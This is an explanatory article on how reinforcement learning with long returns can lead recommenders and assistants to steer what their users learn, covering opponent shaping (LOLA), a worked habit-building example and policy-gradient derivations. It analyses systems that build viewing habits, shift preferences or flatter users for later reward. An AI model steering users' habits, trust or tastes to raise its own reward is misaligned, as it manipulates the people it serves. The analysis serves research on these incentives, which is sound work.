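# How long-horizon reinforcement learning can learn to shape users who are themselves learning

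## Long-term training and users who learn

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it on recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products a person sees, and on conversational assistants such as ChatGPT. Both kinds of system deal with the same people repeatedly, and those people learn as they go. For example, someone who has opened a video app twenty times has a fair idea of what to expect next time.

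What a user learns affects the system's later scores, because it changes whether she returns, what she asks for and how much of an answer she believes. A system trained with rewards that span many visits might therefore come to steer what its users learn. Researchers in opponent shaping, a branch of machine learning, have studied this kind of steering since 2017, mostly in simple games between two programs, and most of the terms for discussing the question come from their work.

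### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it currently observes. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A reward is the score that follows an action. A return adds up the rewards over some stretch of time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

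$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, covers the field at book length.

Suppose a video app's policy picks the videos, and its reward is the number of minutes a user watches per visit. A user watches for 10 minutes today, 8 tomorrow and 6 the day after. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per visit, the return from today is 10 + 7.2 + 4.86, or about 22 minutes. With $\gamma = 0$ it is 10, because later visits don't count. The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on what counts as one step. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per visit, a reward ten visits away keeps about 90% of its value. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 per video and the user watches fifty videos a visit, a reward two visits away keeps about 37%.

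An assistant's policy writes replies, and its reward may be a user's thumbs-up or a score from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. Each conversation is a session, and each exchange within it is a turn. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) note in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that the standard methods for language models typically treat each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward. The return then covers only that reply and excludes what the user learned from it and did the following week. A long return covers many turns or sessions with the same user. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe training over many turns as an active area of research.

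Policy-gradient training is the common way to raise the return. The system acts many times with some randomness. Training then makes each action more likely if the return after it was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse. In symbols,

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t - b(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $V(\theta)$ for the return it earns on average, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that it picks action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The baseline $b(s_t)$ is an estimate of the usual return from that situation, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many runs, and $\nabla_\theta$ (the gradient) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The weight on an action is simply the reward that came after it. The formula has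 no term for the reason that reward arrived, so a long watch counts the same whether the video was good or an earlier one had formed a habit. The stretch of later reward that training attributes to an action is its credit window.

### What a user learns from a system

The simplest thing users learn is whether a system is worth opening. A user whose last five visits to an app ended in boredom expects little of the sixth and may skip it. The app is only an illustration, but people do revise their expectations of an AI system in controlled tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw an AI's answer, chose whether to rely on it, found out whether it was right, and then rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials. When it did, the average change was about as large as a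 Bayesian calculation would give. People may therefore learn about a system in jumps, although an unchanged rating can also hide a small change of mind that the person rounded away.

People also learn how far to trust a system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. In the early conversations, some participants had a helpful model that always argued for the right answer, and others had an unhelpful one that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation relied on the helpful model 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that condition. Reliance tended to start high and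 fall only when participants saw evidence of error, so what users learn about trust depends heavily on which mistakes they see.

Users also learn how to write prompts. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target image with a text-to-image model, in at least ten attempts. Those who had the newer model, DALL-E 3, came closer to the target than those who had DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing their prompts. Some of this adaptation consists of adopting the system's own language. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), users of the image generator Midjourney added more stock phrases with no new content as they went on, and their prompts drifted towards wording to which a language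 model assigns a higher probability. Participants in *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), who were building 3D scenes, picked up the stylistic and lighting vocabulary of the scripts the system generated.

An adapting user is a person whose later behaviour changes because of what she learned in earlier interactions. Her learning state is what she carries from one interaction to the next, such as habits, expectations, trust and skills. Her update rule is how that state changes after each interaction. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers a very small example. Its users report their trust as a whole number from 0 to 10 after seeing whether they and the AI were right, and that level of trust is likely to influence how they treat the next piece of advice. Most systems record only clicks and messages, which don't show the learning state directly.

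These studies show that people learn from the systems they use, but not whether training ever rewarded a system for what its users learned. The clearest work on that question comes from games, where researchers can specify exactly how both parties learn.

### Two learners in the prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet over many rounds, and in each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these rewards, with agent 1's first in each pair:

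| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Agent 1 always gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating, and it gets two points more when agent 2 cooperates than when agent 2 defects. In a single round both agents defect and get −2 each, though both would have preferred the −1 they would get if both cooperated.

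Repeating the game makes better outcomes possible. A player can adopt tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against that policy, a player who defects gains one point now but loses two in the next round, so cooperating is best for a player who cares enough about the future. Two tit-for-tat players each get −1 a round indefinitely, and neither has a reason to change. But two players who always defect also have no reason to change.

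A naive learner treats the other party as a fixed part of its environment and improves its own reward step by step. Two naive learners that start with random policies shift towards defection. A learner that cooperates loses a point at once. Counting only the next round, cooperating makes up for that loss only if it raises the other's chance of cooperating by more than about one half, and a random policy seldom reciprocates that strongly. As both learners defect more, each has even less of the other's cooperation to lose. Once both always defect, a learner that cooperates alone loses a point per round and gains nothing.

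The naive calculation ignores that the other player's policy is about to change, in a direction that depends on how that player has been treated. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) attribute the failure to this omission, because if an agent never observes others learning, its gradients contain no information about how constant defection affects the others' future strategies.

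Naive learners often end up defecting against each other in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, trace this result to experiments that Sandholm and Crites published in 1996. In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the score for permanent mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same when both players were copies of a small language model, Gemma 2. Mutual defection is not inevitable, however. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. They proved that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy if its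 starting estimates are optimistic enough.

### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster and colleagues put the missing dependence into the training rule and called the result LOLA, after the title of their paper. Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ and $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ for the discounted return that each agent expects when those policies meet. A naive learner in the position of agent 1 updates by

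$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

where $\delta$ is the size of its step. It climbs its own return with $\theta^2$ exactly as it stands.

A LOLA agent evaluates its policy against the opponent as it will be after one more lesson. It assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size $\eta$, whose next change will be $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, and it tries to increase $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$. For a small step this is roughly $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, the present return plus whatever the opponent's change is worth to agent 1. Now $\Delta\theta^2$ itself depends on $\theta^1$, because how agent 1 plays determines what agent 2 finds rewarding. Differentiating through that dependence gives the LOLA rule:

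$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$$

The first gradient is the naive one. In the added term, $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ is a table of second derivatives that records how a small change in agent 1's policy would turn the direction of agent 2's learning. The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ (the sign $\top$ only lays it out as a row) records how much agent 1 gains from each possible change in agent 2. Their product is the value to agent 1 of teaching agent 2 something different. (The derivation treats $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ as a constant when it differentiates, a simplification that Foerster and colleagues state openly.)

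In the prisoner's dilemma, the added term favours reciprocity. If agent 1 cooperates when agent 2 cooperates and defects when agent 2 defects, agent 2 gets a higher return by cooperating. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate more, which raises agent 1's return. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a return of −1.06 per round and ended up playing tit-for-tat in 81% of runs, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners.

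Foerster and colleagues say that they use "opponent" for convenience and that their method extends beyond zero-sum games, so a user in the opponent's position could gain or lose. Many later papers write "co-player" instead. When one LOLA agent played one naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.99, so the naive learner did better with a shaper than with another naive learner, though worse than the shaper itself. Other experiments have produced outright extortion.

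### Steering without the derivative

LOLA is a case of explicit shaping, meaning training that computes how the other party's learning update depends on one's own behaviour and follows that gradient. Garcia Segura and colleagues list three limitations of the method. It assumes knowledge of the opponent's learning rule, relies on higher-order derivatives that are noisy to estimate, and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's updates. LOLA also requires access to the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues relaxed this requirement by estimating the parameters from observed play, but the agents then cooperated less. In a game of collecting coloured coins, where cooperation means leaving the other player's colour alone, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time with the true parameters and about 60% with estimated ones. LOLA cannot be applied to a human user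 as it stands, because nobody has a $V^2$ for her or a differentiable formula for what she will learn next.

A second family of methods does without all this. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, describe these methods as extending the time horizon of reinforcement learning to cover several updates of the co-player. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, did this with generic optimisation methods, without taking derivatives of the opponent's learning. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes the usual setup, in which a trial consists of several episodes of the game against one co-player, who updates its policy after each episode. The shaping agent keeps a memory of the games so far but updates its own parameters only after the trial, to maximise reward across all the episodes. If its behaviour in the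 first episode taught the co-player something useful, the benefit appears as ordinary reward in later episodes.

Implicit shaping is steering that arises from maximising a long return, with no model of the learner in the algorithm. The arrangement has a counterpart outside games, where a session corresponds to an episode and whatever a user learns between sessions corresponds to the co-player's update. A company that trains a recommender on a month of each user's visits has built something close to a trial, possibly without considering what those users are learning.

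A long enough return can in principle give a recommender an incentive to steer how its users learn, even when its algorithm contains no derivative of anyone's learning. But the game researchers knew when the co-player would update and arranged their trials around those updates. A recommender's users do not learn on a schedule or by following a gradient, and its credit window may be too short to include the later sessions in which their learning raises its return.

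## How a long return rewards influence over learning

A recommender trained on a long return can get a higher return by accepting a shorter session today, if what the user learns today makes her later sessions longer. Whether it does depends on how fast she learns, how many later sessions count and how heavily training discounts them. A small invented example gives exact thresholds. The policy gradient then shows how training can find this strategy without any model of her learning.

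### A habit that repays its cost

Suppose a user's habit of watching a video app is a number $Q$ between 0 and 1, and it starts at 0.5. A session earns $10Q$ minutes plus the minutes of the one item that the app recommends. After each session the habit moves part of the way towards a signal $r$:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + a(r - Q)$$

The learning rate $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the habit moves. An ordinary item gives 3 minutes and a signal of $r = 0.5$. A short, striking item gives 1 minute but a signal of $r = 1$. (The habit's $a$ and $r$ are different from the actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$ in the general formulas.) The system's reward is the number of minutes per session.

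Take $a = 0.5$. If the app shows ordinary items, the habit stays at 0.5 and every session earns 5 + 3 = 8 minutes. If it opens with the striking item, the first session earns 5 + 1 = 6 minutes and the habit rises to 0.75. An ordinary item in the second session then earns 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 minutes.

| Items shown | Session 1 | Session 2 | Return at $\gamma = 0.7$ | Return at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
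| Ordinary, ordinary | 8 | 8 | 13.6 | 15.2 |
| Striking, ordinary | 6 | 10.5 | 13.35 | 15.45 |

The striking item shortens the current session by 2 minutes and lengthens the next by 2.5 minutes, so over two sessions it raises the discounted return when the discount factor per session exceeds 0.8. It always lowers the return in the final session, because there is no later session to lengthen.

Adding a third session lowers the discount factor needed to make the striking item the better first choice. The ordinary item in session 2 brings the habit back to 0.625, but the third session is still 1.25 minutes longer than it would have been without the striking item. Starting with the striking item now gives a higher return if $2.5\gamma + 1.25\gamma^2 > 2$, which means a discount factor above about 0.61. At $\gamma = 0.7$ the best plan is one striking item followed by two ordinary ones, because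 only one session remains after session 2 and the threshold there is still 0.8.

With unlimited sessions, the extra habit after the first one is $0.5a$, and each later session keeps a fraction $1-a$ of it. The extra minutes are therefore $5a$, then $5a(1-a)$, then $5a(1-a)^2$ and so on. Adding these up with discounting gives the condition

$$\frac{5a\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-a)} > 2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma > \frac{2}{2+3a}$$

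The threshold is 0.57 at $a = 0.5$ and 0.93 at $a = 0.05$. At $a = 0$ the user learns nothing, so the striking item never gives a higher return than an ordinary one. The extra minutes don't depend on the current level of $Q$, so the same comparison applies in every session. Above the threshold, the best policy shows the striking item every time. The habit climbs towards 1 and sessions approach 11 minutes, compared with 8 with ordinary items.

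Without discounting, the extra minutes add up to 5 for any $a$ above zero, so steering a slow learner gains as many minutes as steering a fast one, but the gain comes later. Making up for the 2 lost minutes takes one later session at $a = 0.5$ and ten at $a = 0.05$. A return that stops after five sessions would therefore not reward steering the slow learner, even without discounting.

A longer horizon can also weaken the incentive to influence the user. If the striking item also tired the user and reduced the third session's gain by 2 minutes, the total effect would be a gain of half a minute over two undiscounted sessions but a loss of a quarter of a minute over three. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives an example with this pattern, in which influence becomes optimal as the horizon grows, stops being optimal at 16 steps, and remains suboptimal at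 all longer horizons.

The habit learns from the signal $r$, which need not reflect the user's considered welfare. The striking item might be something she regrets an hour later or a one-minute language lesson she is glad to have found, and the minutes and thresholds would be the same. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about standard engagement metrics, which give no separate value to changes in the user. A system could completely overwrite her preferences and still score well as long as she stayed engaged.

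Carroll and colleagues also give plausible reasons why influencing users might increase the return. More content may be available for some preferences than for others, and a strong preference may produce more engagement than a mild one. But their claim that systems trained over long horizons "will have" direct incentives to manipulate users is too strong as a general statement. In the habit example, a discount factor of 0.5 gives no incentive when $a$ is 0.5, even with unlimited sessions.

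### The user as part of the environment

The arithmetic above used the habit formula, which a real recommender doesn't have. Reinforcement learning can work without the formula because it treats the user as part of the environment, along with everything else the system affects but does not control.

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *PrefRec* (2022), a paper on recommenders trained for long-term engagement, uses this description with users as the environment. Its state covers static facts about a user, such as her age, and changing ones, such as how often she likes or retweets. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), the state is the user and her history of interactions, and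 the transitions are the effect of a recommendation on that state. The paper adds that reinforcement learning can in principle find high-reward policies without knowing the transitions beforehand.

Carroll and colleagues add a hidden internal state $z_t$, which such records miss. It contains enough information about the user to predict her long-term behaviour. Her next internal state depends on the present one and on what the recommender shows her. In the habit example, $z_t$ is $Q$, and her update rule becomes one of the transition probabilities.

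Lu and colleagues set up their games in the same way. The state is both players' policies, which the shaping agent may see only in part, and the opponent's update function gives the transition from one episode to the next.

For a user, one step runs as follows. The system has a visible history $h_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The user, whose learning state is $z_t$, makes some response $y_t$, such as watching for six minutes. The action and response determine the reward $r_t$. Her learning state then moves to $z_{t+1}$. A full run $\tau$ of such steps has probability

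$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(z_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\; p(y_t\mid z_t,a_t)\; p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t,y_t)$$

The final factor is the update rule. It may be as simple as the habit formula or as complicated as a person.

### Why training needs no formula for her learning

The average return $V(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ is the sum of every possible run's return times its probability. Training uses the gradient of $V$ with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$. The parameters affect only each run's probability, so the gradient is $\sum_\tau R(\tau)\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$.

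Nobody can compute that sum directly, since it covers every possible run. The standard remedy, which the notes *Policy Gradients* write out, is the identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$. It turns the sum into an average over runs that actually happen:

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Now take the logarithm of the run's probability. The product becomes a sum:

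$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(z_0) + \sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t) + \log p(y_t\mid z_t,a_t) + \log p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t,y_t)\Big]$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the policy. Once the system has shown the striking item, what the habit does next depends on the item and not on the numbers inside the network that picked it. The other terms therefore have zero gradient, and

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

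The update rule has dropped out of the formula, but its effects remain in $R(\tau)$. The second session after a striking item yields 10.5 minutes if the user learns at $a = 0.5$, and 8 if she learns nothing. Training multiplies the first action's term by a return that includes whichever of these values applies.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general theorem behind this. Their formula for the gradient multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's long-run value. It needs no separate term for how a policy change alters the frequency of states, because the long-run value already accounts for the states the action leads to. For a recommender, those states include users with stronger or weaker habits.

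OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, explains that the rewards in $R(\tau)$ from before an action add only noise to the action's estimated effect. The probabilities of all possible actions always sum to 1, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over actions, and it still does when multiplied by a reward that the action cannot change. With the earlier rewards dropped, only later rewards reinforce an action.

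None of this requires the policy to observe the user's learning state. A recommender that has no information about $Q$ still earns more, on average, after opening with the striking item. Meulemans and colleagues note that the same is true of game-playing agents that remember only the previous round. Such an agent cannot infer its opponent's parameters from its observations, but its training updates still carry information about how the opponent learns. A longer memory lets the system adjust its steering to the individual. Garcia Segura and colleagues distinguish the history within an episode, which an agent needs for strategies such as tit-for-tat, from the context across episodes, which contains information about how the opponent is learning.

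### Reward from this session and from later ones

The rewards after an action fall into those from the same session and those from later sessions. Let $e(t)$ be the last step of the session that contains step $t$. Leaving out the baseline, which does not change the average, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big(\underbrace{\sum_{k=t}^{e(t)}\gamma^{k-t}r_k}_{\text{current session}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k>e(t)}\gamma^{k-t}r_k}_{\text{later sessions}}\Big)\Big]$$

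The training signal for shaping the user comes from the later-session term. Meulemans and colleagues derive this split for games in which the co-player updates its policy between episodes. They include a correction for learners that pool several parallel episodes before each update.

The habit example shows the two terms at work. Suppose the system opens with the striking item with probability $p$, which depends on one parameter through the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, and always shows an ordinary item in the second session. The gradient then works out as

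$$p(1-p)\,(-2 + 2.5\gamma)$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the current-session term is −0.5 and the later-session term is +0.5625. Their sum is +0.0625, so training makes the striking item slightly more common, even though the system doesn't contain the habit formula. A second system, also without the formula, is trained on the same users with returns that stop at the end of each session. It has only the −0.5 term, so training removes the striking item from its recommendations.

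The margin here is narrow because most of the later gain offsets the immediate loss. With unlimited sessions and the same discount factor, the later gain is about 4.1 minutes, against an immediate loss of 2 minutes.

For a frozen user, whose learning state stays fixed, the part of the later-session term that comes from learning averages to zero, but the rest of the term may not. For example, someone who finishes a series tonight has less to watch tomorrow, which changes the later reward even if she has learned nothing about the app. Learned shaping therefore requires a non-zero later-session term, but a non-zero term does not prove that shaping has occurred.

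The co-players in these games learn only between episodes, but people can also learn during a session. A person can learn from an assistant's first reply and act on it in her third message. In a long conversation, some of the reward for steering her learning therefore falls within the current-session term, and training on whole conversations could reinforce that steering even if each return covered only one conversation.

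### The same influence without LOLA's derivative

LOLA instead differentiates through a formula for the other party's next update. Applied to the habit, such a method would calculate that raising $r$ by 0.5 raises the next $Q$ by $0.5a$, then multiply this by the 10 minutes that each unit of habit earns. With $a = 0.5$, this gives 2.5 minutes. Ordinary policy-gradient training finds the same 2.5-minute difference by comparing second sessions of 10.5 and 8 minutes.

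Meulemans and colleagues proved a formal version of this connection. If the shaping agent's policy depends only on the current episode and the simulated learners start from the other agents' current parameters, the policy gradient of the long return equals the total derivative of the returns summed over the learning process. This derivative includes the effect of the agent's behaviour on what the learners learn. Sampling can therefore estimate the effect that LOLA calculates analytically, without needing second derivatives.

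The two methods, however, optimise somewhat different objectives. Meulemans and colleagues compare their sampled method with LOLA-DICE, a 2018 refinement of LOLA. LOLA-DICE assumes that the learner takes exact gradient steps, and it counts only the return after a set number of them. The sampled method counts the return at every stage and allows for learners who update from limited, noisy experience.

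An explicit method also depends on a correct model of the learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that the learning rate LOLA assumes may differ from the real one. In the habit example, if an explicit method assumed $a = 0.3$ when the true value was 0.5, it would predict a gain of only 1.5 minutes in the second session, instead of the real 2.5, and reject the striking item. Training on sampled returns avoids this error because the returns come from the user's actual behavior.

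A correct formula gives the 2.5 minutes exactly, whereas a sampled estimate is noisy because many other things affect session length. Suppose that session lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Over two undiscounted sessions, the striking item gains half a minute in total, and a plain comparison would need about 6,400 users for each opening item before that gain was twice its standard error. Meulemans and colleagues also say that explicit differentiation can provide more detailed information when the model of the learner is accurate. But a company with millions of users may find it easier to run a comparison on thousands of them than to write down how a person learns.

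### What the derivation assumes

The main assumption is that the users' update rule is stable. Meulemans and colleagues state it for games, where shaping becomes an ordinary single-agent problem provided that the co-players' learning algorithms stay constant. The users' learning state can change freely, but experience must keep changing it in the same way, so that a lesson from last month's users still holds for next month's.

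People can break this assumption by learning to recognize a trick. Suppose users start to give striking items less weight, and $a$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Over two sessions at $\gamma = 0.9$, showing the item used to add 0.25 minutes of discounted return, but now it subtracts 0.875 minutes. A policy trained on the users' earlier behavior will keep showing the item until new data correct the policy.

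Such a change is manageable if it follows regularly from the user's own interactions, because we can then treat $a$ as part of her learning state, along with $Q$, and the larger update rule is stable again. A policy trained on long enough returns would account for striking items losing their effect when she sees too many. A change from outside, such as a news story about the app, is harder to handle because nothing in the earlier runs would have predicted it.

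The derivation also fails if the update rule depends directly on the policy's parameters. For example, users might read a published description of a newly trained recommender and become more suspicious before it has shown them anything. The term $\nabla_\theta \log p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t,y_t)$ is then no longer zero, and the standard formula leaves out its contribution to the gradient.

To learn to steer users, the system must link each user's sessions into one return, and the credit window must reach the sessions in which the influence increases reward. The policy must also sometimes try the steering action. In the example the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a system that never shows the striking item gets no information about it. Finally, the training runs must come from the current policy or be corrected for the difference. OpenAI warns that the loss in a policy-gradient program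 has the right gradient only for data generated with the current parameters, and that lowering it further on an old batch can make performance worse.

Even when all of this holds, the result describes the average direction of training and does not guarantee how a finished system will behave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive "revealed" to a learner if the learner would pick up the incentivised behaviour at better than chance rates, given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" only if the learner actually behaves that way. A recommender might face a revealed incentive to build habits and still not pursue it, because the effect is too hard to learn or other incentives outweigh it.

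## What separates learned shaping from other influence

A change in users is weak evidence that a system has learned to steer them. People who open a video app every day for a year will develop different habits and tastes under almost any policy, even one that picks videos at random. Calling an influence "learned" is a claim about how the system came to exert it.

### The definition

A system's behaviour is learned shaping if it meets two conditions:

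- The system's choice depends on how that choice will change the user's learning state.
- Training selected this dependence because the change raised later reward.

The dependence can lie entirely in the training history, since the finished network doesn't need to predict anything about habits. The striking item from the habit example meets the first condition because training would have removed it if it had not affected habits.

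The definition can also be stated as a counterfactual, in which the system would have chosen differently if it had been trained on frozen users. Suppose a twin system has the same network, items, reward and credit window, but is trained on such users. With two sessions and a discount factor of 0.9, showing the striking item loses 2 minutes at first and later gains 2.25 discounted minutes, so training on learning users favours it. With frozen users the later gain never comes, so the twin learns to drop the item.

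The frozen users have to cover the same range of learning states as the real ones. If they were all beginners, the twin might treat experts differently only because it had never trained with any. An experimenter can build a fair twin with simulated users but not with real people, because there is no way to stop real people from learning.

Incidental influence is a change in the user that the system causes but that training did not select for. It can be larger or more harmful than learned shaping.

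### Giving up minutes today

When a system accepts less reward now and gets more after the user has learned something, the sacrifice is strong evidence of shaping once an observer has ruled out explanations that don't depend on the user learning. Some sacrifices lead to more reward even with frozen users. For example, an assistant may use a turn to ask what the user likes, which brings no immediate reward but improves its later suggestions. The twin trained with frozen users would learn to do the same.

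Shaping doesn't have to sacrifice immediate reward, though. Suppose the striking item still adds 2.25 discounted minutes to the next session, but the minutes it gives today vary. Suppose also that training includes a bonus for varied choices, as many methods do, so that the probability of the system opening with the item is $1/(1+e^{-A})$, where $A$ is the item's total advantage in minutes over the ordinary one.

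| Minutes the striking item gives today | Gain or loss today | Probability with frozen users | Probability with learning users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 56% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 3.5 | +0.5 | 62% | 94% |

At 3 minutes, the item involves no sacrifice, and the whole rise from 50% to 90% is learned shaping. At 3.5 minutes, it brings a gain both today and tomorrow, so an observer who looked only for sacrifices would miss the shaping.

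Without the bonus for variety, both systems would learn to show the 3.5-minute item every time. Their final policies would look the same, even though most of the item's advantage for the first system came from the habit. Cutting the item to 2.5 minutes and retraining both systems would reveal the difference, because only the system with learning users would keep showing it.

### Cases that test the definition

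An AI tutor that gives a pupil a hint instead of the answer lowers her score today. The hints are learned shaping if training rewarded the tutor for her scores over a whole term, and hints became common because pupils who got them solved more problems later. They may also be good teaching. If the developers had instead instructed the tutor never to give answers, the pupil might learn just as much from the same hint, but it would not be learned shaping.

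Users can come to trust a good service that hasn't learned to shape them. An assistant trained to make each answer accurate will gain its users' trust if they notice the accuracy. It would give the same answers to users who never changed, so the trust is a side effect. A shopping assistant, by contrast, might tell a customer that a rival's product would suit her better. If training reinforced this because customers who got honest advice bought more over the following year, the honesty is learned shaping.

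In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) simulated users who become more interested in whatever topics a recommender shows them. The users' tastes drifted even when the recommender chose at random. A recommender trained only on the next click can therefore change users' tastes a lot without having learned to shape them.

However, a system labelled "next step only" can still optimise over many steps. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the session, as YouTube's did in 2016. That prediction includes everything the user watches afterwards in the session. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on data from the latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that full reinforcement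 learning would find. The proof is for an idealised system, and the paper lists several ways in which real recommenders differ from it. When this result holds, the system's effective horizon is the period covered by the longest measure it uses. Predicting whether users return next month, for example, would extend the horizon well beyond a single session.

An assistant might flatter a user to get a thumbs-up. When the reward arrives at once, the assistant would flatter a user who never learns just as much. Training did select the flattery, which may be harmful, but not for its effect on what the user learns. If the return spans weeks and flattery also teaches the user to come back for reassurance, training selects it for that effect too. The compliment then resembles the 3.5-minute item, with one reward now and another later.

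A policy can infer a user's type and adapt to it without shaping the user. For example, a recommender may work out that someone likes cooking and show her recipes without changing her tastes. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, separate an incentive to observe something from an incentive to control it, and this policy needs only an incentive to observe. It would still show different things to a cook and a gardener if their tastes were fixed.

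**A fixed policy that tracks nobody.** *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* describes a user's tastes by an arrow $p$ and an item by an arrow $q$, both of length 1. Her affinity for the item, $c = p^\top q$, lies between −1 and 1. Each showing moves her tastes towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes. If the system shows the same item every time, with a step size of $\eta$, the paper's update rule gives

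$$\frac{1}{c_t^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{c_0^2} - 1\right)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, a user who starts with an affinity of 0.2 reaches about 0.81 after twenty showings, and one who starts at −0.2 reaches about −0.81. The policy changes every user's affinity without observing any of them. Whether this is learned shaping depends on how the item was chosen. If an editor picked it for the front page, the influence is incidental. If training selected it because users who saw it repeatedly came to enjoy it, the policy is a learned shaper, even though it never adapts to anyone.

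### Incentive, behaviour and intention

An incentive is a property of the objective and the environment, and it exists before training starts. Farquhar and colleagues analyze incentives with causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. A system can have a control incentive over a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its reward. In the habit example, the chain runs from the recommendation to the habit to later minutes.

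A system has a control incentive over the habit if it could change its return by setting the habit separately from the other effects of its action. This can be true even when steering isn't worthwhile. With two sessions and a discount factor of 0.5, the extra habit adds 1.25 minutes to the return, so the system would gain if it could produce that habit without showing the striking item. But showing the item loses 2 minutes, so the best policy doesn't show it.

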